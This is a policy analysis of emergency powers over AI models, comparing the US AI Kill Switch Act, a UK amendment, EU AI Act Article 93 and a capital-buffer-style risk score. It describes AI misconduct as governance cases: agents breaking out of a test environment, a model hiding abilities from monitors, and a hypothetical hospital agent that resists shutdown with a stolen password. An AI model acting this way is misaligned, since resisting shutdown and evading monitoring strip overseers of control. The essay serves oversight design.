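Several early stress tests failed badly. For years the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac used a model that was based on old data and that it had to disclose to both companies. House prices fell 13 percent in the model's harshest scenario and about 18 percent in the actual crisis. In July 2010 a committee of European bank supervisors passed Ireland's two largest banks, four months before Ireland needed an international rescue. In July 2011 a new European agency passed the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia, which collapsed that October.

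The stress tests run by central banks did better. Investors believed the Fed's results in 2009. When the European Central Bank tested 130 banks in 2014, it first checked the value of their assets, then found that 25 were short of capital. Independence probably helped, because national supervisors had been reluctant to expose problems at their own countries' banks.

Independence made the central banks' stress test results more believable, but the results were useful because regulators also had public money and access to banks' records. In 2009 the US Treasury stood ready to put capital into any bank that failed its test, so regulators could publish bad news without starting a run. The European Central Bank could insist on seeing the largest banks' books because it was about to take over their supervision. Independence also did not guarantee good supervision. Congress loosened the rules for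 medium-sized banks in 2018, and Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 before the Fed had ever put it through a full stress test.

Regulators can compare a bank's capital, as a percentage of its assets, with a required minimum, but an AI agency would also have no similar measure to use. Nguyen and colleagues note that models soon become too capable for the standard tests and that a result can be out of date once a developer changes the model. An independent agency could report this uncertainty honestly but could not remove it. It would also need to keep its tests secret, as the Fed long did with much of its stress-test modelling, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to pass.

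The lesson that carries over best is that testers need protection from anyone who would suffer from bad news. For AI, this includes the government as well as the companies. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre must test models for national security risks and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Its staff might hesitate to publish a finding that would help a foreign government justify such rules.

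### Whose name belongs on an order to stop

Independence is harder to defend when the agency wants to halt a technology. Issuing an order like the one against Anthropic in June means deciding who bears a large loss and how much risk a society should accept. By Paul Tucker's tests, those choices belong to politicians. If such an order turns out to be a mistake, voters should be able to punish whoever gave it, and they cannot vote out a board of engineers. Frazier reaches a similar conclusion from constitutional law, arguing that power over companies should be "unmistakably governmental where coercion begins".

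The June order also shows the weakness of leaving everything to politicians. It had a cabinet member's name on it, but the public had no independent finding on the jailbreak to judge the order by.

An independent body should therefore assess the danger, but an elected leader, or a minister who answers to one, should sign the order to stop a model. The leader could overrule the testers, but would have to reject a finding that others could read, at least in summary. This arrangement also suits American constitutional law, since the president controls the person who gives the order and Congress may be able to protect a body that only tests.

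The testers would still need access to unreleased models, and they could lose their protection if they had a legal right to demand that access. As a partial solution, Nguyen and colleagues suggest multi-year contracts that secure both access and funding, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result.

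## How could emergency powers over AI be both fast and accountable?

Before an elected leader can properly order a company to stop a model, a law has to define the emergency, limit what the leader may order and let someone else overturn the decision. The Commerce Department had no such law in June 2026 and relied on export controls. By August, legislators in the United States and Britain had proposed emergency powers written for AI, and the European Commission could use one it already had.

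### Four designs

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July, according to the official record of the U.S. Congress. The bill would require large developers to keep the ability to shut down their models, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so. It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if their developer earned at least $500 million from such systems in the previous year. A new developer could therefore be exempt for a year or more.

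In Britain, MPs led by Labour's Alex Sobel tried to add a similar power to a cyber security bill. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), which had supporters from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, would let ministers write regulations giving themselves "last-resort powers" over data centres and the AI systems that run in them.

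Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, which is already law, lets the Commission "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. Chatham House recommends contingency powers that any government could adopt, but leaves most of the details open.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | UK amendment | EU AI Act | Chatham House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
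| Who may act | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence | The Secretary of State | The European Commission | National governments |
| Trigger | A "covered incident" has occurred outside testing | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI has helped to compromise a computer network, posing a catastrophic risk | When "necessary and appropriate", for instance after an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk | Conditions fixed in advance |
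| Measures | Proportionate steps, from suspending some users to a full shutdown | Shutting down AI systems or whole data centres | Requiring fixes, or restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model | Demanding data and imposing temporary restrictions |
| How long | No limit | No limit | No limit | "Temporary", with no figure |
| Review | The Secretary, then a federal appeals court; a report to Congress, with no deadline | A report to Parliament within seven days; the High Court | The EU's courts | Courts and public scrutiny |
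| Penalty | Up to $20 million a day | Up to two years in prison, in a later version | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None proposed |
| Status | Introduced in July 2026 | The government rejected the idea in September 2026 | Enforceable since August 2026 | A recommendation |

Under the American bill, a covered incident can be any of the following:

- A model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
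- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, killing at least 10 people or causing at least $100 million in damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second requires harm, and the fourth is so broad that a Secretary could apply it to fairly ordinary misbehaviour. But none applies to red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail, or to other structured tests. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI revealed its part in the Hugging Face attack. It is unclear whether the bill would have covered that attack, because OpenAI was testing its agents at the time, but they had broken out of the controlled environment that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires.

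The fine for defying an order, $20 million a day, may be too small. In March 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each had revenue of about $52 million a day. If a company made most of its money from the model covered by the order, paying the fine could cost less than obeying. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a court order would be harder to ignore.

The lack of a time limit is a more serious weakness. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. Silence would count as a refusal, and the order would stay in force throughout. The company could also go to the appeals court, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. The June order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, so a similar order could easily end before the court ruled.

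### Britain's different answer

The House of Commons debated the cyber security bill on 16 June. The kill switch was not among the three amendments that Valerie Vaz MP (2026) lists as going to a vote. Two members of the House of Lords, Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron, then proposed it again. Their version, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), added the prison terms and extended the power to companies that provide AI on a large scale, wherever they run it. They also renumbered the paragraphs without correcting the cross-references, so the duty to tell a company about its right to go to the High Court refers to the wrong paragraph. Legislators can easily fix this mistake in August, but they might miss a similar one in a law they pass overnight.

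In September, the UK government rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for dangerous AI, arguing that blocking a model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). On 19 October, it proposed its own change to the bill, meant to help it understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes the change as very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

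Ministers therefore wanted information more than a way to shut AI systems down. The Hugging Face attack supports this preference, because the first problem officials faced there was a lack of information, before any lack of power. But if an inspector finds something dangerous, someone also needs to be able to act on it.

### Plans and early warnings

Two years earlier, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, had examined whether the US government could detect and respond to three threats: an AI system that escapes human control, a foreign actor that steals a model's weights, and users who get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. The dispute over Fable 5 resembled the third threat but involved hacking rather than biological weapons.

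China divides emergency management into prevention, warning, response and recovery phases. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), by James Zhang and colleagues, suggests building the first two on the safety policies that leading AI developers have published. Under such a policy, a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities before release and decides in advance which safeguards each result will require. But a company can rewrite its own policy. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that Anthropic's earlier policies included commitments to pause, and that its 2026 version replaced these with safety roadmaps and risk reports.

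Chatham House wants governments to prepare international agreements in advance too. It points to the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which countries agreed to phase down a group of gases used in refrigeration. A US-led draft had been ready for years, so negotiators could move quickly once they had political support. For AI, governments would settle the main duties, wording and enforcement beforehand, then pick the parts that suited the crisis when one came. Chatham House also recommends giving AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, setting up response teams of experts from allied countries, and rehearsing emergency responses.

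The Kigali draft saved governments time writing the agreement, but they still took years to decide they wanted one. An attack like the one on Hugging Face lasts days, so agreements between experts, who can share findings without waiting for a treaty, would probably help sooner.

Mehta's proposal is the most detailed, and copies the bank rules that followed 2008. It covers models that companies use internally, often before the public sees them. A report of a problem would go through these steps:

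1. A company's testers, an outside researcher or a government evaluator reports a dangerous ability, a loss of control, a security breach or a hidden flaw.
2. A government coordinator judges how serious it is and checks for similar reports from other companies.
3. The coordinator passes it to a standing group of experts on cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, or theft and sabotage.
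4. The group follows a playbook written beforehand, which might mean isolating a network, withdrawing access or, in the worst cases, alerting the National Security Council.

The second step is especially useful because the coordinator would know if one jailbreak worked on models from two companies in the same month, even if neither company realised it. Nobody had collected the equivalent data on banks before 2008.

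### A safety buffer for AI

Banks with riskier loans must hold more capital, and Mehta would similarly require companies with riskier models to do more testing and accept tighter restrictions. One of three measures of risk estimates how much damage a model could do if it misbehaved:

ECAR = C × A × R

ECAR stands for effective compute-at-risk. C is the number of calculations used to train the model. A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely used model in the industry.

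In Mehta's example, a company's internal research agent took 3 × 10²⁶ calculations to train and scores 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach. Multiplying the three gives 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the company has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so its autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and its reach 0.25, which would give 6.4 × 10²⁵. Mehta uses the higher figure, so a company that hides more gets a worse score. In this case, the higher figure puts the agent above an illustrative cut-off of 5 × 10²⁵ and into the strictest tier.

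The agent also falls short on testing. The minimum is 1,000 hours, and testers have spent 1,680 hours on it, but these count as only 588 because the company's own staff did most of the testing. The company would have to stop the agent from changing software that its products rely on until after an independent audit.

The formula has several weaknesses. A model locked in a test environment scores close to zero because it has almost no reach, yet OpenAI's agents broke out of one. Mehta sets only a small minimum reach for the most capable models. The scales are also relative, so a model's score falls when a competitor builds a more autonomous one, even though the first model is no safer. Mehta considers this adjustment suitable for comparing risks across an industry, but it could relax the rules on existing models just as the industry became more dangerous.

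Companies could also choose flattering estimates, as banks did with their own risk models. Mehta would counter this with standard scoring tables and outside audits. Mehta concedes that nobody could act as a central bank if the buffers failed, which makes good emergency orders more important.

### One case, hour by hour

No existing proposal combines speed with a firm time limit and early review, but a law could. Suppose American hospitals use an AI agent to manage their computer networks, and an outside evaluator discovers that the agent sometimes refuses to shut down. This example uses invented facts and deadlines, and assumes the government's testing centre has the staff it now lacks. Days are counted from the Secretary's order.

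| Time | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The evaluator | Sends the developer and the testing centre the records of 20 test runs. In 6 of them, the agent ignored an instruction to shut down and used a stolen password to keep working. |
| Hour 1 | The developer | Saves its records and starts searching customers' logs, as the law already requires. |
| Hour 10 | A second team, at the testing centre | Builds its own version of the test and sees the same failure in 5 of 20 runs. |
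| Hour 14 | The developer | Replies that the agent fails only when it has an administrator's access. It has found one hospital where this happened. |
| Hour 16 | The head of the testing centre | Sends the Secretary of Homeland Security a written finding and the narrowest remedy likely to work. |
| Hour 18 | The Secretary | Orders the developer to remove the agent's administrator access for seven days, and sends the order and evidence to a federal court and the relevant committees of Congress. |
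| Hour 24 | The Secretary | Publishes the order, the reasons and the expiry date, but not how to reproduce the failure. |
| Day 3 | A judge | Hears the developer, and can narrow or cancel the order. |
| Day 7 | The judge | Lets the order lapse, or extends it to day 28 if the evidence still supports it. |
| Day 28 | Congress | The order ends unless Congress has voted to continue it. |

The second test makes bad luck a very unlikely explanation. If the agent failed only once in a hundred runs on average, the chance of five or more failures in 20 runs would be less than one in 700,000. The tests cannot show that a real hospital's network would behave the same way, so the one case in the developer's logs is important evidence.

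Whether the Secretary could act under the AI Kill Switch Act also depends on that case. Failures during structured tests don't count under the Act, so the Secretary could not have acted before hour 14, or at all if the search had found nothing. The British amendment would be stricter, because a minister would need to believe that a compromised network posed a catastrophic risk. The European Commission could act on the tests alone, but Article 93 sets no deadlines, and the Commission's AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the developer.

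The order comes after 18 hours, slightly faster than the AIG loan. The hospitals keep most of the service, but their staff have to take over some of the agent's work. Moving users to a backup or an earlier version of the model would help here, and the American bill would have officials consider doing so.

Letting the order end on day 28 is risky, because Congress might fail to agree on an extension while the agent was still dangerous. But if an order continued until Congress voted to end it, the president could veto that vote, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both houses to override the veto. An order based on a few days of evidence could then last for years, so expiry is the better rule for most orders. For a model that might cause mass deaths, the law could let the judge renew the order for a week at a time, as long as the evidence still supported it.

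### Fixed triggers or discretion

Chatham House proposes that emergency powers take effect automatically when conditions set in advance are met. Officials often put off bad news, as the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did, and a fixed trigger would keep that from delaying the response. It would also apply equally to a politician's friends and to companies the politician dislikes.

The case for discretion is that nobody can list every danger in advance. Section 13(3) covered "unusual and exigent circumstances", and a more precise clause might have excluded AIG. If the trigger is $100 million in damage, officials also can't act until that damage has occurred. Mehta adds that companies learn to stay just below a fixed limit.

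Mehta would copy a compromise from bank regulation. Bank regulators watch a published measure of how fast lending is growing compared with the economy. When it rises, they have to decide publicly whether banks need more capital, but they don't have to require it. An AI law could work the same way. Once a second team had confirmed a failed test, the Secretary would have 24 hours to act or explain why not. Under the American bill, officials have to report to Congress only when they issue an order. The British amendment also requires a general report every six months on what might cause an AI emergency. Neither would require an official who ignored a particular warning to explain why.

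### Secrecy or disclosure

Secrecy can protect people while engineers repair a flaw, since a public description would help attackers. It may also encourage companies to report problems, so the American bill would exempt the confidential information they submit from federal and state freedom of information laws.

But customers need to know that a service is about to change, and other developers' systems may have the same flaw. The public also can't tell whether officials are treating companies equally unless it can see the officials' reasons. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic stayed secret for four days, while outsiders could only guess at its legal basis.

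British legislators have already had trouble settling how to scrutinise similar powers. The cyber security bill would let ministers give directions to protect national security. In February 2026 an MP asked whether some part of Parliament would be able to scrutinise even redacted directions, and the minister said yes. A letter nine days later said that ministers would lay copies before Parliament by default, except where national security made this impossible (TheyWorkForYou, 2026).

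An emergency order rarely needs to be secret. Officials can publish what they have restricted, why, and for how long, and withhold the technical details until a set date. A judge and a few legislators should see everything immediately. The Fed already tells congressional committees who its emergency borrowers are long before it tells the public.

### Narrow or broad powers

The British amendment would allow ministers to shut down a whole data centre. A data centre may also run hospital records and payment systems unrelated to the AI model, so shutting it down could do more harm than it prevents. The American bill suggests gentler steps, such as slowing a model down, cutting its computing power or disabling one of its abilities.

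Supporters of broad powers can answer that officials might not know which step will work. If AI agents had spread through a data centre's computers and its owner could not remove them, cutting the power might be the only option. Officials are also tempted to stretch laws that are too narrow, as the Fed did when it turned a loan into a purchase of Bear Stearns's mortgage assets.

A law could include both kinds of power but make the drastic ones harder to use. For example, it could let the Secretary alone disable one feature for a week, but require the president's signature and a judge's approval within a day to shut down a data centre. This would delay the response in the worst emergencies, though probably only by hours.

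### Attacks on the switch

Anyone who can shut down a widely used model can also do great harm with that power. Westminster Brief (2026) reports that during the Commons debate, the MP who chairs Parliament's national security strategy committee said Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China. Someone could potentially have stopped their public transport remotely. A hacker who controlled a switch for the hospital agent could do the same to hospitals.

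The American design reduces this danger because the government would send an order for the company's staff to carry out, and would have no direct control of its own. An attacker would have to forge the order or break into the company, and staff could check an order by calling the Secretary's office. The British amendment would require secure communication channels and regular exercises, which any version of the power needs. The controls should be on systems that the model cannot reach, since it might interfere with them.

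### Copies and foreign models

A shutdown order cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, so the British government's objection is correct for those copies. But an order could still work on closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves and can turn the models off. Lieu has pointed out that such models are already hacking other companies without permission (the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)). If the dangerous agent were running in British hospitals, removing it there would also protect British patients, even if hospitals abroad kept using it.

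Britain also has to worry about other countries cutting off its access to AI. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, reminded MPs that the US government had just withdrawn foreigners' access to Fable 5. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports the related argument that British firms need to rely less on foreign technology. A domestic power to stop a model would not help a hospital whose AI supplier had been cut off by the US government, so the hospital would also need a backup.

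### Political abuse

A government could use emergency powers to punish a company it dislikes. Mehta warns that officials might also use safety reports to spy on companies' abilities, demand hidden access to their models or force them to help intelligence agencies. Yet Mehta suggests that the reports could go to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export rules that Lutnick used against Anthropic. After the June order, a company would hesitate to tell that bureau about a dangerous failure. Mehta treats the choice of bureau as a hypothesis to test and proposes penalties for using reports for other purposes, review by courts, and an expiry date for the whole system unless legislators renew it.

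The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have allowed the June order. Someone had got around Fable 5's safeguards, but there was no public evidence of deaths or major damage, and the model had apparently done what its user asked. A determined Secretary might still have argued that the model was pursuing a goal Anthropic did not intend. A tighter definition would rule out that argument.

The bill would not be enough, because it leaves export controls as they are. A government that could not meet the new law's conditions could use export controls instead. Congress prevented a similar workaround in 2008 by barring the Treasury from using the Exchange Stabilization Fund to guarantee money market funds again. An AI law could likewise forbid officials from using export controls to take a model away from Americans.
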